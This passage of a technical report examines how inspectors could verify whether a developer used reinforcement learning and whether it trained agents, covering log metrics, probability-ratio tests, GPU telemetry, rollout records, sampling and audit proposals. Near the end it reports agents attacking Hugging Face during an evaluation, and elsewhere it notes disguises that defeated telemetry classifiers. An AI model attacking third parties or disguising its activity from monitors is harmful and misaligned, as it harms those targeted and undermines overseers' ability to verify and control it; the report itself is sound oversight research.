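$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big(\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y_l)\big),$$

so the preferred and rejected answers get equal and opposite weights. The size of those weights separates the two methods. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a DPO weight starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.038 once the margin between the implicit rewards reaches 0.5, passing through every value in between. GRPO with two answers per prompt gives +1 and −1 whenever their rewards differ, or zero for both when they don't.

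### Probability ratios that average one

PPO's probability ratio, which many versions of GRPO also use, compares the current policy with the older one that generated the text. If the older policy really did sample the token, the expected ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a)}\right] = \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a)} = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = 1.$$

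Suppose the older policy gave "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the current one gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The ratios of current to older probability are 1.125 and 0.5. On text that the older policy generated, the ratios average 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. On text with equal numbers of both words, they would average 0.81. The average therefore tests whether the model in the denominator generated the text.

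The average logarithm of the ratios gives a second check. On text from the older policy, it equals minus the KL divergence of the older policy from the current one, so it can't be positive. In the example it is −0.044. A supervised update tends to give an average above zero because it makes its own training text more likely. The result for reinforcement learning is exact only for text that the update did not use, since an update can also raise the probability of the answers it learned from. Answers that the program generated and then discarded would suit this test better, and some asynchronous runs discard more than half.

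An average of exactly 1 can also be uninformative. With one update per batch, every ratio is 1 on any text, so the test is useful only if the ratios vary. In the earlier PPO example, the KL from the previous policy was 0.008 nats per token, which corresponds to a spread of about 0.13 in the ratios. Over 10,000 roughly independent tokens, the average has an uncertainty of about 0.0013, so an inspector needs either many tokens or a sizeable update.

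The ratios must also be measured before any correction. When vLLM generates the answers, Hugging Face's program by default limits the ratios between trainer and generator to a fixed range, but it can instead set ratios outside the range to zero. After either correction, the ratios may not average one. They also may not average one if the sampling temperature is other than 1, unless the program adjusts the probabilities for it.

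Offline reinforcement learning can also pass the test if the developer stored the original probabilities with the answers. The ratios can be used to identify which model wrote the text, but not when it did so.

### Likelihood and entropy

The earlier comparison of a model's loss with its entropy works without an older copy of the model. Given the text so far, $s$, the expected negative log-probability of the next sampled token is

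$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[-\ln\pi(a\mid s)] = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s) = H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)).$$

When a model samples a long text at temperature 1, the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens agrees with the average entropy, because the two are equal in expectation at every position. The printed loss in a reinforcement learning run is not a cross-entropy, so an inspector who wants to test for this agreement needs the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens and the entropy over the same tokens. Some programs log both only as averages over different sets of tokens, which can produce a false mismatch.

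Sampling temperature can also separate average negative log-probability from entropy. Huang and colleagues sampled at 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely. A policy that gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and one other token 0.2 would then write "yes" 88% of the time. Its average negative log-probability would be 0.39 nats, although its entropy is 0.50 nats. A gap therefore doesn't show that the text came from another source.

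Agreement is also weak evidence, because a well-calibrated model shows it on ordinary text. The average ratio is weak evidence too, because it is close to one on any text for which the older model is well calibrated.

The test is more useful if it compares the model's loss with its entropy on both the training text and ordinary text. If reinforcement learning has raised the probability of "yes" to 0.95, the policy's entropy and its average loss on text it samples itself are both 0.20 nats. On ordinary text in which "yes" appears 80% of the time, its loss is 0.64 nats. If loss and entropy match on the training text but differ clearly on ordinary text of the same type, that would be fairly good evidence that the model generated its own training data. The test requires a saved checkpoint and a suitable comparison text, and it works only if training has changed the model's predictions enough.

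### Hardware readings

Readings from power meters and on-chip counters don't depend on the names a developer chooses. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether such readings can distinguish training from other work. They recorded nine measurements once per second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, on nine models of Nvidia GPU. The 1,404 runs comprised 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, using 30 seconds of readings. It missed about 1% of the training and wrongly flagged about 3% of the rest.

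Training differs physically from inference because it includes a backward pass, in which a program computes the gradient. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a token requires about three times as much energy as reading it. A simple threshold would still fail to separate the two, because 101 of the 286 inference configurations examined had a ratio of calculations to memory traffic in the range for training. Patterns in the measurements over time were more useful than their levels.

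Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured current with a coil around the power cables of a single H200 GPU. They collected 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the program updated the weights, because that step depends on memory speed. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kHz, and reducing the sampling rate by a factor of 256 lowered accuracy only to about 95%.

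Both studies also tested deliberate disguises, some of which defeated the first classifier, but detection usually improved after training on similar examples.

Neither paper lists a reinforcement learning run. Rahman and Tajdari's training runs were supervised jobs of various sizes, on machines with at most eight GPUs. Gargiulo and Kulp trained only by fine-tuning, and their inference runs read batches of text without generating any. Rollout workers spend most of their time generating text, so the 97% figure doesn't directly apply to them. The studies are good evidence that hardware readings can reveal weight updates, but they don't show that such readings can also reveal which algorithm computed them.

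### Power during generation and training

Generation and training load a GPU differently because generation depends mainly on memory speed and training on arithmetic speed. In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) lowered the clock speed of 32 Nvidia H100 GPUs during a GRPO run with a 30-billion-parameter model. Each phase took about as long as before but drew less power, with the largest drops in training and in the step that computes log-probabilities.

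The energy savings also reflect how long chips wait. Selected clock settings reduced energy per training token by 5% to 12% when generation and training took turns on the same GPUs. The reduction was 24% to 28% on separate groups of H100s that worked in turn, partly because each group could run at a lower clock speed while it waited for the other. Power readings from such a cluster would repeatedly show one group becoming busy as the other became idle.

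The GPUs that generate answers also wait for one another. According to *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took more than 95% of the time once answers could reach 32,000 tokens or more. The first GPU to finish then sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. GPUs would go idle one by one as they finished their answers, and all would start again after the update. A supervised job that reads from a file is unlikely to produce this pattern.

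Some simpler metrics, such as GPU utilization and average power, are misleading. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains that "GPU utilization" usually means the share of time in which the chip is running any program. A chip that is mostly waiting for its memory can therefore show high utilization during generation. Average power doesn't identify the method either. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports 620 to 649 watts per GPU for pre-training but 272 to 361 watts for DPO, which generates no text during the run.

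*Singularity-Bench* (2026) shows a similar contrast on a very small scale. An AI agent carried out several development tasks in one session each. Pre-training kept all four GPUs busy most of the time, while reinforcement learning used them in short bursts. The bursts may partly reflect how the agent organised its work, so this is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

In a large run that generates and trains on separate machines, a reading from one chip can correctly identify inference or training without showing that the chip is part of a reinforcement learning run. Microsoft AI's largest job used 4,096 GPUs for generation and 768 for training. If Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had the same error rates there, it would label about 18% of the chips as training at any moment. A company that serves one model to customers while fine-tuning another could produce the same figure.

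An inspector would need to see the whole cluster to detect the loop. If the generation and training groups take turns, their power readings alternate. If they overlap, both may stay busy, and the inspector would need network records of the weight transfers described earlier. Failures can also reveal the connection, because a trainer that depends on rollouts runs out of work soon after the generators stop.

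*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that cloud companies already collect chip-hours, power draw, network layout and bandwidth use for billing and operations. However, each provider has records only for its own machines, and nobody collects them for hardware that a developer owns. If a developer buys rollouts from another company, the alternating pattern is split between two sets of records.

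### A ranking by durability

The value of a sign depends partly on how much a developer would lose by training without it. No published experiment measures this loss for every sign, so the order below, from smallest loss to largest, is a judgment based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Sign | What a run without it gives up | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Names of metrics, files and jobs | Nothing | Supervised runs in reinforcement learning libraries, DPO |
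| Critic and KL penalty | Little in many recipes, stability in some | Supervised training with a KL penalty |
| Clip fraction above zero | Repeated use of each batch | Offline reinforcement learning |
| Generation and training visibly taking turns | Training on fully up-to-date answers | Regular pauses for evaluation |
| Separate machines for generation | Speed, especially in large runs | Evaluation, service to customers |
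| Weights that sum to zero for each prompt | The cheap comparison that replaced the critic | DPO, offline reinforcement learning |
| Environments that respond during a rollout | Practice at acting over several turns | Agent evaluations, collection of transcripts |
| Recent weights generating text that returns to the trainer with scores | Reinforcement learning from fresh rollouts | Online distillation, repeated rejection sampling |

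Developers have already dropped many of the signs in the upper half for ordinary engineering reasons. Hugging Face's defaults alone remove the critic, the KL penalty, repeated updates and the separate generator. An inspection method that relied on these signs would miss many openly described runs.

The relations that depend on who wrote the text belong near the bottom of the table, because they stay the same under any algorithm as long as the policy samples its own training text at temperature 1. Other kinds of training can also produce them, so their presence does not prove that a run used reinforcement learning.

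Some developers might accept even the performance loss in the last row, since plain rejection sampling came within 4 points of GRPO in the mathematics experiments by Xiong and colleagues. A developer who switches to rejection sampling no longer needs frequent weight transfers, but the loop remains and runs through files and separate jobs. Only training on text from another source, such as another company's model, removes generation from the developer's own records.

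A sign's durability also depends on the kind of run. Environments are near the bottom of the table because they provide the results that a model practises responding to. Single-turn training doesn't need them, since a developer can score finished answers directly.

### Series missing from the log

Leaving a series out of a log doesn't affect training, however durable the underlying quantity is. The program must hold rewards and advantages in memory to compute the update, but it doesn't have to write them to disk. The ranking therefore doesn't account for omission.

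Many metrics are missing for ordinary reasons. Hugging Face leaves out the KL column when the KL penalty is off. Tunix logs entropy only if the developer uses it in the loss, and logs the time spent waiting for rollouts only if generation and training overlap. NeMo RL exports metrics only when telemetry is active, and even then exports only some of them, including reward, KL and entropy but not clip fraction. Someone who had only the exported data could wrongly conclude that the run didn't use clipping.

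A missing value is also different from a zero. If NeMo RL can't find a series from its generator, it leaves a gap instead of a zero, which would look like a real measurement. It also leaves a gap when the generator restarts during a step. If an inspector filled these gaps with zeros before analysing the log, the generator would falsely appear to have stopped.

When a metric is missing from a log, an inspector can work out whether the software would have written it with the recorded settings. If Hugging Face's program ran with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the log should contain a KL series. A Tunix run that used PPO should have logged returns and values. This comparison requires the configuration file and the exact version of the software. It also assumes that the developer used the standard logger. Tunix accepts a custom logger that needs only two functions, one to write a number and one to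 close the log. If the developer used one, the inspector has to read the logging code.

An inspector can recompute missing entropy and KL values from saved answers and checkpoints, and can recover missing rewards by rerunning the scoring program if it still gives the same scores. Other records may duplicate the missing information. In NeMo RL, the inference engine counts the tokens it generates, separately from the count of tokens that reached the controlling program. An optional setting also records how fast the engine generates text and how fast the system accepts it for training. If these counters show millions of generated tokens but the training log contains no answer lengths, the developer would have to explain what happened to the text.

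## How detailed a log must be to tell agentic from single-turn training

A developer may admit to using reinforcement learning but claim that it never trained an agent. To check that claim, an inspector needs to know whether anything outside the model responded to it during a rollout, and many logs aren't detailed enough to show this. Developers keep records at roughly five levels of detail: the job record, averages for each training step, the full configuration, one record per rollout, and complete transcripts.

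Five invented runs show what an inspector can learn from each. All five use GRPO with rewards of 0 or 1, so their reward curves could be identical. In the maths run, the model writes one answer. In the tested-code run, it writes a program once, and a sandbox then tests it. In the chat run, it talks to a second model that plays the user. In the calculator run, it pauses in the middle of an answer, receives a result and continues. The fifth run trains the software agent from the earlier example, which repaired a program in six turns.

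| Run | Processes besides trainer and generator | Model messages | Tool calls | Tokens from outside after the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tested code | A sandbox after each answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat | A second model | 6 | 0 | 300 |
| Calculator | None | 1 or 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Software agent | A sandbox during each rollout, another for grading | 6 | 5 | 4,000 |

The calculator run has two possible message counts because some programs would treat the answer as one message with a gap in it, and others as two.

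### The job record

If the calculator runs inside the training program, the job record looks the same for the maths run and the calculator run. The record shows the second model in the chat run, but a maths run graded by a language model would have one too. The tested-code run and the software-agent run both start sandboxes, possibly from the same images.

The timing of commands in the sandboxes can distinguish the tested-code run from the software agent. In the repair example, the agent's sandbox was idle for 60 of its 150 seconds while the model wrote its messages, but the sandbox that only graded the patch was busy throughout. Testing a finished answer seldom requires pauses between commands, so several idle gaps suggest an agent. A single gap at the start may only mean that the service prepared the sandbox early. An inspector needs the time of each command, because the totals don't show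 the number of gaps.

An inspector who knew that a run was one of these five could tell apart eight of the ten possible pairs from the list of processes alone, because one run has a sandbox or a second model that the other lacks. Maths and calculator look identical in that list, and tested code and software agent differ only in sandbox timing. The inspector could tell both of these pairs apart by average tool calls if the log includes them, or otherwise from the configuration. A real inspector would not know the candidates in advance, and would usually need the configuration to find out what a second model or a sandbox was for.

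Cruder measurements, such as power use, would help even less. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to classify a chip's activity from such measurements if a state were trying to hide it, although temporary access to the code might make it feasible. They were considering how to detect large training runs. Telling agentic from single-turn reinforcement learning by power use is probably harder, because both alternate between generating and training.

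### Averages for each training step

How useful averages are depends on which ones the program logs. retrain's *Logging & wandb*, a manual page for a training library, lists the average reward, the share of correct answers, the share that reached the length limit and the number of answers per group, among other metrics. It lists no count of turns or tool calls. An inspector could recognise reinforcement learning from these metrics but couldn't tell the five runs apart.

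If the program does log turns, an average of exactly 1 proves that every rollout was single-turn, because each rollout has at least one model message. Rounding weakens this test slightly. In a batch of 1,024 otherwise single-turn rollouts, one forty-turn rollout would raise the average to 1.04, but one two-turn rollout would leave it at 1.00 to two decimal places.

Averages above 1 are harder to interpret because they hide mixtures. If 95% of rollouts have one turn and 5% have forty, the average is

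$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 40 = 2.95.$$

A run of only three-turn chats would log almost the same number as the mixed run, but in the mixed run the forty-turn rollouts produce 68% of the model's messages. Because of this, it would be misleading to describe the training as 95% single-turn, even though 95% of the rollouts are.

The average does set an upper limit on the number of long rollouts. If the average is $m$ turns, the share of rollouts with at least $k$ turns is at most

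$$\frac{m-1}{k-1},$$

because each of those rollouts exceeds the minimum of one turn by at least $k-1$. An average of 2.95 therefore allows at most 5% of rollouts to have forty turns or more. It is also compatible with there being none.

Logging the maximum removes most of the ambiguity, since it would be 40 in the mixed run and 3 in the chats. It doesn't show how common the long rollouts are. A histogram does, and for a batch of 1,000 it needs only one line:

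```
turns        1     2-9    10-39    40
rollouts   950       0        0    50
```

Averaging over time can hide a mixture too. If a developer trained on single answers for 950 steps and on forty-turn tasks for the last 50, the average over the whole run would again be 2.95 turns. The per-step series would show the jump from 1 to 40, but a summary table for the run would not.

### The full configuration

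The configuration shows what the rollouts could contain. If it limits the model to one message, provides no tools and allows no other way to insert text into the rollout, the inspector can tell that the run was single-turn without any rollout data.

A limit of 50 turns doesn't prove that a run was agentic. The model may have answered immediately every time without calling any tools, or the developer may have attached an environment to only a few tasks. It is therefore easier to use a configuration to rule out agentic training than to confirm it.

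The configuration also has to be complete. The copy that retrain sends to a logging service contains 19 settings, including the model, the group size and the sampling temperature, but none that describes a tool, an environment or a limit on turns. Besides the full configuration, an inspector needs the training script, the code of the tools and the list of tasks. With all of these, an inspector can identify each of the five runs. The sandbox in the tested-code run is part of the reward function, whereas the software agent's sandbox is part of its tools. The simulated user and the calculator each have their own entry in the configuration.

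### One record per rollout

To find out what actually happened, an inspector needs a record of each rollout. A short one is enough:

```
rollout  task     turns  tool_calls  model_tokens  outside_tokens  reward
88101    maths        1           0           900               0       1
88102    maths        1           0         1,150               0       0
88103    repair      40          39         9,200          31,000       1
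```

An inspector can use a computer to go through every such record in a run and find the exact share of rollouts with tool calls, the longest rollout, and the environments where the long ones occurred. This works even if the run mixes agentic and single-turn training.

Software for training agents already has most of this information, because it must track which tokens the model wrote in order to mask the rest. *Agent-R1* (2025), which presents a framework for such training, argues that a single flat sequence of text is no longer enough for agents and that the software has to represent each step separately. The paper adds that some tasks require the program to select, rebuild or compress earlier turns. The final context may therefore no longer contain the early steps, so an inspector should ask for counts from each step.

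The lengths of the messages, in order, are particularly informative. For the software agent in the earlier example they are:

```
model    200        400       100       300       100       100
sandbox      3,000       50       700        50       200
```

These eleven numbers show that the model wrote six messages with five responses between them, but they don't include any of the text. The calculator run would have a short response in the middle of a long answer, and the maths run would have a single number.

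Token counts don't show what the outside text was or whether it depended on the model's actions. The chat run's 300 outside tokens could be a simulated user's replies or a fixed list of questions that the program sends regardless of what the model writes.

### Complete transcripts

In agentic training, the environment's next observation depends on the model's latest action. Suppose a program instead asks the model five exam questions in a row. The rollout record shows five turns and some tokens from outside the model, but the questions would be the same if the model had answered with nonsense. The task is therefore closer to five separate prompts than to an agent's work.

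GRPO makes it easy to check whether the outside messages are scripted, because it generates several rollouts from the same prompt. If the messages are identical in every rollout even though the model wrote different things, they come from a script. A program can compare hashes, short codes computed from each message, so nobody has to read the text. Different hashes are weaker evidence that the messages respond to the model, because a clock time or a random number would also change the hash.

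Transcripts also make it possible to repeat part of a run. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running parts of declared workloads, in a data centre both sides trust, as one way to check a developer's account. For an agentic rollout, the inspector would have to supply the environment's original responses, since a website may respond differently the second time. The log would therefore need to include those responses, not just token counts.

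#### How many transcripts to read

People can't read every transcript from a large run, so an inspector has to take a sample. If a share $p$ of rollouts is agentic, a random sample of $n$ contains at least one of them with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, the sample must be at least

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Share of agentic rollouts | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
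| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of rollouts an inspector needs to sample hardly depends on the size of the run. If none of 299 randomly sampled rollouts is agentic, the inspector can be 95% confident that agentic rollouts make up less than 1% of the run, but can't conclude that there were none.

The sample has to come from the whole run, because 299 rollouts from one batch would miss a later stage of agentic training. Rollouts of the same prompt usually share an environment, so 299 rollouts in groups of eight provide little more information than about 37 separate ones. The inspector should draw at most one rollout from each group.

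Sampling messages is a more efficient way to find long rollouts than sampling rollouts, because long rollouts contain more messages. If 0.1% of rollouts have forty turns and the rest have one, about 3.8% of the model's messages come from the long rollouts. A random sample of 77 messages then has the same 95% chance of including at least one long rollout as a sample of 2,995 rollouts, provided that each message is labeled with its rollout.

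#### Truncated transcripts

Sampling helps only if the saved text is long enough. retrain keeps the first 200 characters of the prompt and the first 500 of the model's answer, along with the reward and the answer's length in tokens. At about four characters per token, 500 characters is about 125 tokens. The software agent's first message had 200 tokens, so a program with these limits would cut the text off before the sandbox's first response and save about 2% of the 5,200 tokens after the prompt.

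Files cut in this way could look much the same for all five runs. An inspector could read 2,995 of them and find no sign of an agent, unless the first words of the prompt mentioned tools or the model called one almost immediately. By contrast, the eleven message lengths take up fewer than 50 characters and show the structure of the whole rollout.

Saving disk space is a weak reason to truncate transcripts. A million rollouts of the example's length would take up about 30 gigabytes as plain text, while one copy of a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes. Truncated transcripts are enough for a developer who only wants a quick look at the model's style, which is probably why such limits exist, but they are nearly useless for telling agentic from single-turn training.

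### Where the definitions disagree

Even complete transcripts don't settle whether the chat and calculator runs are agentic, because researchers disagree about what counts as agentic training. *Relax* (2026), a paper on a training system, includes calculators and code interpreters that the model calls mid-generation among its examples of agentic reinforcement learning. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that some researchers call single queries with tools "multi-turn", and that this has caused confusion and made results hard to compare. The definition in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) allows tool calls, terminal operations and code execution as actions, which covers the calculator. A message to a simulated user fits that paper's equations but is not among its examples.

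The tested-code run is not in dispute, because the model sees no test results before the rollout ends.

A law would have to choose a line, and the choice determines which records an inspector needs. Four possible rules treat the remaining runs differently:

| Rule forbids training with | Chat | Calculator | Software agent | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any response from outside during a rollout | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Rollout records, and transcripts to identify scripts |
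| Any tool call | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Number of tool calls |
| More than ten model messages | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Maximum number of turns |
| Tools that can change files or other systems | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Code of the tools, and number of calls to each |

The limit of ten messages is the easiest rule to check, but it would permit the software agent, which needed only six. In these examples, forbidding tools that can change things comes closest to the ordinary idea of an agent, but it would permit an agent that spends hours only searching and reading websites. None of these rules is obviously right, and a developer who disputes a finding may disagree with the rule more than with the evidence.

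### What outsiders would be able to see

Proposals for outside oversight give inspectors very different amounts of detail. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies:

| Assurance | Records of training that the auditor receives | When the authors expected it to be feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Written statements about training | Already |
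| Moderate | Samples of training logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, some training data | Early to mid-2026 |
| High | Detailed logs, training data, full accounts of computing power | Possibly early 2027 |
| Very high | Logs that reveal any tampering, across all infrastructure | Possibly late 2027 |

The recommended minimum is limited assurance, with moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Under limited assurance, an auditor would have none of the five kinds of record and would have to take the developer's word that it trained no agents.

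Moderate assurance may be enough, depending on what the sampled logs contain and how they are chosen. The records of computing power would resemble a job record, but the "sample of training logs" could consist of per-step averages or individual rollouts, and it could be random or selected by the company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors at this level assume the sampled areas are representative. If an auditor could specify a sample of 299 random rollouts with their turn counts, they could tell agentic from single-turn training fairly well in runs the company had disclosed, but they would miss undisclosed runs.

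*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is stricter in some ways. It would require developers to report any training run above $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations before it starts and to give inspectors supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run in writing after checking that the code used only techniques from an approved list. The definition of a training run explicitly includes reinforcement learning, so the list could allow single-turn training and exclude agentic training. Inspectors could read the code to see which one the developer planned.

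These rules amount to a very complete configuration. But in reinforcement learning, most of the training text doesn't exist before the run, so the inspectors would see the tasks, environments and tools, but no rollouts. The draft also allows monitoring during the run and access to checkpoints on request, but leaves the details of monitoring to an annex. That annex would have to require rollout records for the inspectors to know what the model did with the tools and environments it was given.

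The threshold would also leave most small agentic runs unreported. Training on a token takes roughly six operations per parameter, and generating it takes about two more. A 14-billion-parameter model could therefore generate and train on about 89 billion tokens before reaching $10^{22}$ operations, enough for some 12 million rollouts of the example's length. Scher and colleagues chose the threshold to prevent superintelligence and judged that models trained at this scale had so far appeared harmless, so the gap matters only to someone who wants to use the treaty to ban agent training itself.

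In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the same institute, Cankaya argues that inspectors need much finer evidence. He expects totals, such as the number of operations or the share of computing power used for training, to be insufficient against a state that develops AI in secret. He proposes capturing evidence that identifies every pass through a model, and thinks the input and output text would be the most useful kind. Interpreting honest logs is an easier problem, but the mixture example shows that it also takes more than totals and averages, since an honest average can't show whether 5% of the rollouts had forty turns. For honest records, an inspector would need only the counts for each rollout rather than evidence of every pass through the model.

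The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is at the other extreme. On its model documentation form, developers give a general description of the stages and methods of training, and totals such as the amount of computation. A developer could complete the form accurately without giving a number of turns. The form can show whether a developer openly describes agentic training, but it contains too little detail to check a denial.

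### Transcripts that outsiders have read

Outsiders have already examined records of this kind at a leading developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their main material included about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

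The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which the investigators had to reconstruct. Most were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and many ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, reading the whole set at a normal speed would take a person about 65,000 hours. The investigators therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while. Checking only whether a run was agentic is much easier, because an ordinary program can count turns and tool calls without interpreting them.

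OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used a particular message board. That was sensible for investigating the attack, but a set chosen this way can't be used to estimate what share of all rollouts had some property. To check how complete the set was, METR randomly sampled 100 messages from the board, tried to trace each to a transcript, and estimated that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

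These records came from an evaluation, and the investigation did not cover incidents during training. The case shows that a developer can let outsiders read complete transcripts, but it does not show that anyone outside has read the rollouts of a training run. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the investigation's terms and limited its time and scope. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts in future investigations to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data.

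### Confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep these records secret. Competitors could copy a full configuration. Transcripts may be even more valuable, because a competitor can train its own model on them. Xiao and colleagues improved an existing agent with only 78 transcripts. METR's investigators could read the agents' reasoning in full, but OpenAI allowed them to quote only thirty passages, for reasons of intellectual property. Baker and colleagues add that verification without adequate limits could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it.

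One reply is that companies already share secrets under controlled conditions. Brundage and colleagues point to financial audits and company takeovers, in which a separate team reads confidential documents and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would give someone an advantage. AI auditors could similarly work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, under agreements with penalties for leaks. The draft treaty would forbid inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the facility. These measures reduce the risk of theft but don't stop auditors from remembering what they read. Brundage and colleagues recognise that an auditor who works for several AI companies could carry information between them.

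Cankaya's design would show the inspector much less. The developer keeps the records and gives the inspector only signed hashes, which would expose any later change to the records without revealing their content. The inspector later chooses records at random, and the developer enters them into an isolated computer that checks them and releases only an answer in an agreed format. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, calls the general principle "structured transparency", meaning the parties agree on a narrow set of claims to check and keep everything else private. Amodo builds such tools and so has an interest in their adoption. Its system is still a pilot on a single rack of chips, and Cankaya presents his design as a draft for others to criticise, so neither is evidence that the method works in a large data centre.

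Trade secrecy is a much weaker objection to releasing turn counts than to releasing transcripts. For a check on agentic training, the isolated computer could release only the largest number of turns in the sample and the number of rollouts with tool calls. Even the message lengths for every rollout would reveal little about how to reproduce a model. Nvidia has already published the turn limit and context length for its own software agent. A developer who refused to provide such counts would need a better reason than trade secrecy. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification.
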